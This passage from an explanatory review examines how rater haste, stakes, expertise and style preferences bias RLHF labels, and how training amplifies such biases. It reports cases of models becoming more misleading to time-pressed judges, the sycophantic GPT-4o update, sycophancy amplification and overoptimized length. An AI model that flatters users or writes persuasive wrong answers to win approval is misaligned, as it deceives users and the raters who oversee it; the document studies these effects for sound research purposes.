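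The programming task had milder problems. The training program cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real supervisors often can't check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not describe the missing text and presented the set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in a normal RLHF system.

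They did not repeat the part with human judges. A repaired model would presumably make fewer errors, but nobody knows whether people would catch the ones that remain. The original human results are still valid as a measurement of the judges. Trained people with a financial reason to reject the model's persuasive wrong arguments accepted about two thirds of them, whatever caused the model to write them.

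### Can haste or missing stakes explain these errors?

The reading judges made these mistakes even though they earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The bonus may still have helped, but Wen and colleagues had no group on flat pay, so we can't tell whether judges without a bonus would have done worse. The result is consistent with the Nairobi experiments, where people worked longer for a large reward but seldom gained the information or method they lacked.

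Judges had three minutes, and the average passage was probably around 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of it, although they could also look for particular sentences. More time probably helps on this task, since the known correct answers came from people who had no time limit.

But the time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the increase in errors by itself. Wen and colleagues also had people judge the output of a model that was rewarded only for correct answers. The false positive rate rose much less than under ordinary RLHF. The most natural reading is that the time limit kept judges from checking everything and, together with this, RLHF produced persuasive answers that passed the checks they did make.

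In the same test, the models trained on correctness became more accurate, but the judges' approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model's explanations were unconvincing, and the judges often said they were unsure. So the quality of an argument may lead a judge under time pressure to reject a right answer as well as accept a wrong one.

The people whose judgments trained the first reward model for the reading task had no time limit, yet the model trained with that reward still became more misleading. This is only weak evidence that haste during training wasn't to blame because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, the reward model had no access to the story. It could not have learned to recognize correct answers however patient the judges were. The experiment therefore can't show whether unhurried labels would produce a better model when the reward model has the information it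 needs.

A developer who pays raters for correct verdicts but gives them too little time should still expect many errors, particularly when the answers come from a model trained to win approval.

### Explanations, sources and waiting times

More recent experiments also show that an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a question-answering study in which researchers independently varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

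An explanation that raises trust in both right and wrong answers does not necessarily help people tell them apart. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If an explanation adds ten points to each, they accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the gap stays at 30 points. In the two-weight formula, the explanation would act like style, even if it contains relevant information.

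Sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. By contrast, the MTurk workers who produced Anthropic's 2022 data often preferred answers with broken links. Links probably help people judge substance only if they have a reason to open them.

Inconsistent explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Judges in Wen and colleagues' study likewise reported noticing when an argument contradicted itself. As models become more consistent, people lose this clue, and wrong answers become harder to detect without outside information.

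*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar test with money at stake. Participants earned $3 for judging eight AI answers, plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. People who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterward judged more of its answers correct, and one kind of explanation led them to accept far more wrong answers than the others did. Only 25 people were randomly assigned to each condition, so the differences between kinds of explanation are uncertain. All participants could earn the bonus, so this experiment does not show whether the bonus made them more careful either.

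The delay before an answer appears can also affect how people judge it. In an experiment described in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who waited two seconds for an answer rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did. They also rated it as less useful than the nine-second group did. Delay could therefore affect the labels people give while chatting with a model, but it should not affect the many paid raters who see two finished answers at once.

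### Crowdworkers and experts on the same texts

In Wu and Aji's study, experts and crowdworkers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08). Other comparisons also show wide gaps between groups of judges, although few isolate style.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzes ratings from SummEval, a collection of model-written news summaries. Experts agreed closely with one another about whether a summary was consistent with the article (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less about its fluency (0.59), and least about the relevance of its content (0.40). MTurk workers agreed with one another about equally on every quality, between 0.48 and 0.51. Agreement between the two groups was never above 0.25.

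The crowdworkers agreed with each other more than with experts, so they were not choosing at random, and they seem to have shared a different standard. A halo effect could also explain why they agreed to a similar degree on every question, though the ratings alone can't show whether style produced it.

Laypeople may also be more generous than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave supportive messages higher average scores than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest that people without training may rely on how a message makes them feel. But empathy is partly meant to affect how ordinary readers feel, so experts have a stronger claim to be right about whether a message follows a counseling technique than about whether it is comforting.

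Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred the ChatGPT answer to a human one 39% of the time, although 52% of the ChatGPT answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to a wordy, chatty style. But people chose the human answer in most cases, so style did not usually outweigh substance.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) evaluates whether AI assistants support people's ability to make their own decisions. 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses, and each response received about five ratings. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was low, at 0.32. When the workers disagreed with an AI judge, the researchers usually sided with the AI. They suspected that the workers knew too little or had spent too little time, but could not tell which. Because the researchers had designed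 the task, they may have found it easier to agree with a judge that followed their definitions closely.

Most comparisons of experts with crowdworkers have the same problem. The two groups usually differ in pay, recruitment, training and time spent, as well as in knowledge. The gap between their judgments shows that the choice of judges affects the labels, but developers can't use it to decide whether to hire specialists or give generalists more time.

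### Randomly assigning stakes and effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to separating these conditions. They asked 2,784 Americans recruited through Prolific to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person checked ten figures against the original table. The researchers randomly decided who could earn a bonus for good performance, who had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether the first three figures were right or wrong.

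The bonus had no consistent effect on performance. In the earlier research that Beck and colleagues review, some studies found that performance pay made people more engaged, while others found no effect, and higher fixed pay did not reliably improve labels.

People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Rejecting a figure took more work than accepting it, which gave people a reason not to notice errors. Asking raters to edit or explain only the answers they find fault with may create the same risk. Meta's editing step for Llama 3, for example, could teach hurried raters to accept answers as they stand. Requiring the same amount of work whatever the verdict should avoid this.

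People's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favored automation more often accepted bad suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task, so reviewing AI errors could not have caused those attitudes. A vendor that recruits enthusiastic users of AI may therefore get raters who trust it too readily.

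This experiment concerned errors in a number, which had no confident tone or attractive layout, so it doesn't show whether a bonus reduces the influence of style. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a task closer to RLHF, in which 90 Prolific workers compared pairs of answers and earned a bonus if they got certain check questions right. The "right" choice was the answer earlier raters had preferred, after the researchers filtered out unreliable pairs. Such questions can identify careless workers, but if the earlier raters had favored polished answers, the bonus would reward the workers for doing the same.

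Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people stay closer to an AI system's suggestion when they have less time to decide. This supports the prediction that haste makes AI errors harder to correct, but sticking to a suggestion is different from preferring a longer or more confident answer.

None of these experiments randomly assigned raters of AI answers to different time limits, stakes or levels of expertise and then measured how much style influenced them. Experiments that do this for even one of the three conditions are hard to find. Most of the evidence that rating conditions change the effect of style therefore comes from other tasks, or from comparisons between groups that differ in several ways.

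Such an experiment would not have to be large. Researchers could write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, produce a plain and a polished version of both, and randomly give raters three or 15 minutes. If raters chose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one 62% of the time in one group and 47.5% in the other, as in the earlier example, about 185 independent judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because several judgments from the same person are not fully independent, but Hosking and colleagues collected 7,200 annotations for their experiment on tone alone. Expertise would be harder to assign at random, though researchers could give some raters a short course on the subject first.

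## Statistical studies of preference datasets and user votes

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can look for the influence of style in existing labels. These are plentiful and come from real raters and users, but nobody controlled how long they took, what they knew, or how good the answers were.

### Longer answers may also be better

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected answers 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. The researchers take this as evidence that people favor length and formatting, but it could also mean that better models write longer answers and use more lists.

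*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues, first posted in 2023, that had already found a correlation between length and preference labels. As with essay length and marks, it is hard to tell how much of this correlation is a reward for length itself.

The usual method is a regression like the two-weight formula, with a score for quality and one or more measures of style. It estimates how much more often the longer answer wins among pairs with similar gaps in quality. The method works well only if the score measures the quality that raters respond to.

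Suppose a rater cares only about substance (q = 1, s = 0), and answers that are one unit longer are on average 0.3 units better. A regression that includes length but leaves out quality will give length a weight of roughly 0.3, although the rater ignores it. Adding an imprecise quality score removes only part of this false effect. About half remains if the errors in the score vary as much as the real differences in quality that length doesn't predict. If weak models pad their answers, so that longer answers are worse on average, the regression will instead understate a real preference for length.

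Comparing datasets has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets judged by GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 gave an overall verdict, and lists were 11.8 percentage points more common in the preferred answers. In the other, it first scored qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the difference was 6.6 points. The researchers suggest that scoring specific qualities first reduces the influence of format. Nvidia's guidelines for human raters are meant to have the same effect. But the two datasets also differed in their prompts and competing models, so the scoring procedure may not explain the gap.

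### Matched answers and the labels behind four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing only one feature of an answer at a time. They did this for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to add the feature. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as how smoothly a text reads, GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites and left out the original answer.

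For every feature except vagueness, the researchers paid Prolific workers $1 to judge a pair, at a rate of about $15 an hour, or about four minutes per pair. The workers had passed Prolific's test for AI tasks, could declare a tie, and had to explain their choice. Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each feature. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so the researchers, who knew what the study was about, judged those themselves.

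The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs. On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The table compares people's and models' preferences with the labels in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. For the training labels, it shows how often the preferred answer had the feature when only one of the two did.

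| Feature | Training labels | People, on matched pairs | Reward models, on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 46% | 34% | 60% |
| List structure | 66% | About 90% | 90% |
| Jargon | 54% | 21% | 48% |
| Flattery | 47% | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |
| Vagueness | 4% | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

Only the reward models' preference for lists has a clear origin in the training labels, and that preference closely matched people's. The labels slightly favored jargon and slightly disfavored length. They strongly disfavored vagueness, yet the models chose the vaguer answer in most matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. That may be true of jargon, but an imbalance against long or vague answers can't by itself explain why the models prefer them.

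The matched pairs may not isolate a single feature, which could explain part of the puzzle. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific one is in paragraphs, so a reward model that favors lists could score the vague answer higher because of its format. In an example of added length, the short answer describes exercise as good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long one adds useful advice to do at least 30 minutes a day of something like jogging or cycling.

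The way the researchers counted ties may also inflate the disagreement. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but people could say neither was better, and the formula counts a tie as a choice against the added feature. Suppose people see no difference in 20 of 100 pairs, and a model scores the longer answer higher in 12 of those. These 12 would count as disagreements even though nobody preferred the shorter answer. For the same reason, the 34% for length doesn't mean people preferred the shorter answer in the other 66%.

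The training labels are also weak evidence about human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human, but Skywork combines several public datasets in which AI systems produced or scored some of the pairs. The Prolific judgments are more useful, and suggest that paid, screened people who have a few minutes per pair and must explain their choices do not generally favor padding or unnecessary jargon. The same people strongly favored lists when the answers differed little in other ways.

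People and reward models chose the flattering answer at similar rates, about half the time or a little less, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. AI systems used directly as judges, such as GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer far more often, in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs.

The researchers also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. One model retrained against length, jargon and vagueness together scored the longer answer higher 45% of the time, down from 60%. But retraining against lists raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preference for lists and now favored them too little. Developers who train against every style effect can therefore make a reward model match its raters less closely.

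### When one person gives two different ratings

Researchers can also use existing data to check whether people agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't express a preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. They tested this in PRISM, where people scored language models' answers, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

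Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers concluded that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. Some of them may have a simpler explanation, since PRISM participants often scored answers from several models together. A plain greeting may deserve a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a strange one, much as people valued Hsee's dictionaries differently when they saw them separately and together.

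PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| A question about Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

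About the same share of people contradicted themselves on the first two requests, but the average ratings of the two wordings clearly differed only for the reactor request. Individual changes on the software request nearly canceled out, as random errors would, while many people's ratings of the reactor request moved in the same direction. This may be because one wording mentioned "ignoring alarms" and the other used drier language about suppressing shutdown mechanisms. Only the reactor pattern resembles a style effect that collecting more ratings can't remove.

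In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the people whose harm ratings varied most within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Their appendix supports smaller figures. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

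According to the appendix, the researchers counted flipped verdicts by simulating panels of five people, drawn either from everyone or from only one half. The majority verdict changed on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts when panels came from only the consistent half, and on 11 when they came from only the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%, while 17 is about 11%. Some verdicts would presumably also flip if the researchers dropped a random half, but they don't report how many.

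Their measure may also count good judgment as inconsistency. Two prompts on the theme of self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who rates one 10 and the other 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates both 90. This could help explain why the "consistent" people gave higher harm ratings on average.

These results provide little direct evidence about style. PluriHarms participants rated requests without seeing any answers, so they never chose between a polished answer and a plain one. A rater's consistency also doesn't show how much they value style, because an inconsistent rater may be noisy and give little weight to either substance or style, while a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

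Raters' age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in their ratings. In the study's statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 11% of the variation, and differences between harm themes accounted for about half. A vendor may therefore gain more by changing which questions it asks than by screening out a certain type of rater.

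Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of tasks. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 ratings budget. A developer could adapt this to measure the effect of style by showing a rater the same pair again later, with the formatting of one answer changed. If raters often switched to the reformatted answer, the formatting would be the likely cause.

### Votes from people who wrote the prompt

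Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote without pay. Unlike paid raters, they have no deadline or written guidelines, and they ask whatever they like. Researchers often use their votes to train models as well as to rank them. Wen and colleagues, for example, used them to train one of their reward models.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the style regression described earlier. LMArena's update, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and emoji in April 2025. Later entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describe changes in method but give no newer coefficients for length or formatting.

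| Feature | 2024 | 2024, with length left out | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | none | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a bigger gap than 500 against 520. It then puts all the features on a common scale. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, a typical advantage in length gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, compared with less than 51% for a typical advantage in lists.

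In the middle column, which omits length from the regression, lists seem to matter more than three times as much, because answers with lists are usually longer. An unmeasured difference in quality could inflate the coefficient for length in the same way.

Even a 56% chance of winning a single vote corresponds to about 43 points on the Elo scale, which is enough to reorder closely matched models. When LMSYS controlled for style in 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

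The regression doesn't hold the quality of each answer fixed, so it may attribute votes to length when a model wrote more because it had more relevant information to give. LMSYS said it planned randomized trials of length and formatting, which would be much better evidence. Until then, a model that explains its reasoning well may lose some deserved credit when the leaderboard removes the effect of length.

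Tone is even harder to separate from content. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which models wrote them. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone were all below 0.05 in size, far smaller than the one for length. In LMArena's own example of a negative tone, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The model complains that the user didn't need to mention that Sally is a girl, then answers seven. The correct answer is one, so someone who votes against this reply may dislike the tone, the wrong answer or both.

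Users sometimes ask for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, and Arena suggests this comes from requests such as "Roast me". A cheerful answer to that prompt fails on substance. The effect of style also seems to vary with the type of task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects in its search leaderboard, and it stopped applying style control there by default while it studied them.

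### The thumbs-up button and the GPT-4o rollback

People who use ChatGPT for their own work have more at stake than most visitors to a public leaderboard, because they may act on the answer. They can rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

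In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI released the update after small trials with users looked positive, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

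This is evidence that feedback from people who use the answers can still favor an agreeable manner over substance. It doesn't show how strong that preference was, because OpenAI changed several things in the same update and did not publish the effect of each one. Training could also have turned a small preference among users into a large effect.

A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label. A user normally judges one answer alone, without a plainer one beside it to make flattery obvious. Most users never press the button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

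Flattery may also work better on users than on paid raters because users are the ones being praised. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, raters chose the flattering reply only about half the time, but the researchers had generated the opinions being flattered, such as the claim that modern art is lazy. A ChatGPT user who shares a business plan hears praise for their own work. A personal stake can make people think harder about a question, but it also gives them a reason to enjoy hearing that they are right.

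### Do style effects shrink when users replace paid raters?

The available figures for length show no clear difference between paid raters and unpaid Arena users, although users, who have no deadline, should rely less on style if low stakes and time pressure cause raters to rely on it. If a typical length advantage on Arena means an answer about twice as long as the other, users would choose the longer of two equally good answers about 56% of the time. Wu and Aji's MTurk workers chose a correct 100-word answer over a correct 50-word one about 67% of the time, but a majority of the paid workers preferred the longer answer in only 34% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs.

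These groups judged different answers, which may explain more than the difference in pay does. Wu and Aji's longer answers gave more detail, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for answers that were longer but otherwise unchanged. Arena's answers come from companies that want to win its votes. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). That version dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style and tone.

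The prompts differ as well. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, note that a single leaderboard score can hide how models perform on different kinds of prompts. If users ask many easy questions that both models answer correctly, style will decide many votes even if users care little about it. Paid raters may receive harder prompts, on which one answer is more likely to be wrong.

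Users choose their own prompts, so they know what they meant, as Anthropic's workers did in 2022. But a user who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly equipped to notice a factual error. A paid rater told to look things up may catch errors the user would miss.

Unpaid voters aren't always careful either. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. Many of its visitors come to compare models and may never use the answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking in which voters have slightly more at stake, because they compare answers during their own chats and the interface encourages them to continue with the model they chose.

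Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, so that people vote partway through a conversation they started for their own purposes. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder. Arena found that even with a task of their own, people responded to things other than quality. They favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been talking to, and Arena now corrects for both. Perhaps some people wanted to get on with their task and picked the first acceptable answer, or liked an answer that sounded like the conversation so far.

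More votes would not make the comparison reliable, because better judges can look more biased toward length. Suppose again that answers one unit longer are 0.3 units better on average, and that the regression leaves out quality. The coefficient for length will then be roughly s + 0.3q, which is 0.8 for the careful rater from the earlier example (q = 1, s = 0.5) and 0.62 for the hasty one (q = 0.4, s = 0.5). Both raters have the same preference for length itself, but the careful rater's coefficient is higher because that rater responds more to the quality that comes with length. So if users paid closer attention to substance than paid raters did, this regression could make them appear to care more about style.

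To fix this, both groups would have to see the same pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair would have to match in quality and differ only in style. Otherwise, the longer answers might still be better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took their questions about length, lists and jargon from Chatbot Arena, so a first test could be fairly simple. Arena could show pairs like theirs to some of its visitors and compare the votes with those of the paid workers.

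## What theory says about a rater bias once a model is trained on it

RLHF repeatedly adjusts a model toward answers that score higher. The actor in Ware and Williams's lecture films followed fixed scripts, so although his charm raised his ratings, the ratings didn't change his later lectures.

An effect size from a lecture or essay study measures how far style moved ratings when the material stayed the same, so it doesn't translate directly into an effect on a model. The effect on a model also depends on how many raters share a preference, what the reward model learns from it, and how strongly training optimizes for high scores. Under idealized assumptions, simple algebra shows how much each factor can matter.

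### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

If 100 independent raters are each equally likely to choose a polished answer or an equally good plain one, the share who choose the polished answer will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%. Adding raters would reduce this random error, but it would not reduce a bias they share, like that of the hasty raters in the earlier example.

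Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how much the average preference shifts when only some labels come from affected raters. If a fraction f of the labels shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ. For example, when 20% of labels shift by 15 points, the average shifts by three points.

Raters who share a vendor, a trainer and a schedule may also make the same mistakes as one another. A standard formula from survey research gives the number of independent raters who would provide as much information:

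effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between their labels. With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 100/10.9, or about 9. The typical error in the example above then grows from 5 points to about 17. Adding more raters from the same pool hardly helps, since even with 10,000 the effective number would be just under 10.

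Drawing raters from separate pools helps more. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 workers in five unrelated groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The formula assumes groups of equal size and one label per rater. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so these numbers are only illustrations.

Correlation among raters makes their average judgment less certain, but doesn't by itself shift it toward style. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by using several vendors, but if they all impose short time limits, the shift toward polished answers will remain. The usual test of a reward model, which compares its predictions with labels held back from training, may not reveal the shift, because if those labels come from the same raters, they contain it too.

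### A hypothesis about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who focus mainly on raters' psychological state, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and put off advice. A model trained on these raters' labels would then answer distressed users this way, but not users who ask ordinary factual questions.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material.

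Their audit would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure how early each answer offers validation and how much it offers compared with advice. They plan a pilot with three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. It would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it couldn't show that strained raters caused a difference. GPT-4o, not people, judged the new answer pairs used to train these models.

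A direct test would need companies' records of what each rater had read and for how long, or an experiment that varied raters' conditions. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines. Haste is better documented than strain, and the same algebra applies to it.

### Noise keeps the order of answers

Noise shrinks both weights in the two-weight formula equally, while haste may shrink only the substance weight. The table shows how this affects the order of three invented answers, using the weights from the earlier example. Each score is q × substance + s × style.

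| Answer | Substance | Style | Careful (q = 1, s = 0.5) | Noisy (q = 0.4, s = 0.2) | Hasty (q = 0.4, s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but plain | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| In between | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Thin but polished | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Careful and noisy raters put the thorough answer first, while hasty raters put it last. Noisy raters produce smaller gaps between answers, so a developer needs more labels to recover the right order, but no number of labels from hasty raters will recover it.

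In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a simulation that supports the point about noise. They had a large reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, random errors flipped 33.6% of the labels. The best results still improved with more data along a curve of the same general shape, though the fit was slightly looser. The errors were random and most common when two answers had similar scores, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when raters share a tendency to overlook substance.

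### How a 55% preference can become 98%

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually a number t multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for each answer differ. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the result is:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / t)

A small t means a weak penalty. For any two answers, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(reward gap / t).

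If raters choose a polished answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The table shows how often the trained model would choose the polished answer, given the penalty and how often the starting model chose it.

| t | Odds multiply by | Polished answers, starting from 50% | Polished answers, starting from 10% |
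|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If the raters' preference were 60% instead of 55%, the 98% would rise only to 99.97%. Therefore, with a weak penalty, the direction of a bias can matter more than its size. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case with no penalty, where a 51% preference leads the model to give the majority's answer every time.

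Real pairs usually differ in substance too. Suppose the plain answer is 0.3 units better in substance and the polished one is 0.4 units better in style. With the same three sets of weights and the same even starting odds, the results are as follows.

| Raters | Reward gap in favor of the polished answer | Raters choose it | Trained model chooses it, t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −0.10 | 47.5% | 12% |
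| Noisy | −0.04 | 49% | 31% |
| Hasty | +0.08 | 52% | 83% |

The choices of careful and hasty raters differ by less than five points, which a small experiment might not detect, but the models trained on those choices differ by 71 points. A developer with noisy raters could get the same result as with careful raters by lowering t to 0.02. With hasty raters, the same change would raise the share of polished answers to 98%.

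These calculations assume that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly, that the model being trained chooses between only two answers, and that training reaches the ideal solution. The effect will be smaller if training stops early or starts from a model that rarely writes polished answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that later training or a developer's standing instructions may override what a model learned from raters.

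The value of t also means little unless the scale of the rewards is known, so 0.05 is an example, not a typical setting. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that the ideal solution isn't always less varied than human answers. Whether it is less varied depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison.

### When training makes a bias grow

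Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that there are only two answers. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their algebra applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

The starting model's possible answers to a prompt can be split into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it. Within each group, exp(reward / t) is averaged, with more weight on answers the starting model is more likely to write. Training increases agreement if this average is higher for the agreeing answers than for the corrections, and reduces agreement if it is lower.

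When the penalty is strong, this is nearly the same as comparing the two groups' average rewards, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high scores can decide the result. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.65. If the starting model agrees half the time, training at t = 1 lowers that share to 45%. But at t = 0.2, the few high-scoring answers raise it to 94%.

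If raters usually prefer corrections but give very high ratings to a few especially charming wrong answers, strong optimization can make a model more sycophantic. The starting model can limit this change, because if it almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has few sycophantic answers to make more common.

Shapira and colleagues also work out which labels make the average reward higher for agreement. The reward depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a preference for the agreeing answer in most pairs isn't enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.11, so the average reward is higher for correction. Raters' firm rejection of a blatant error can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. A timer that makes them miss blatant errors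 would remove this protection.

To see how often rewards favor agreement in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

They then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less common on the rest. Optimization amplified whatever the reward model scored highly, including truthful answers.

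This test supports the predicted direction of the change, but it doesn't show that human raters caused the preference for agreement. The scores came from reward models that were already trained, which may have learned that preference in other ways. The researchers also instructed a model to agree or to correct, so its answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when raters write their own prompts, because the raters may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt and reward an answer that confirms it. If so, Anthropic's 2022 workers, who wrote their own prompts, may have been less willing than other raters to reward an answer that corrected them.

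### Past the range that raters judged

A model can become biased toward style even if its raters are not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example. If the longer answer is always better in the pairs that raters see, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training can then produce answers far longer than any the raters judged, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

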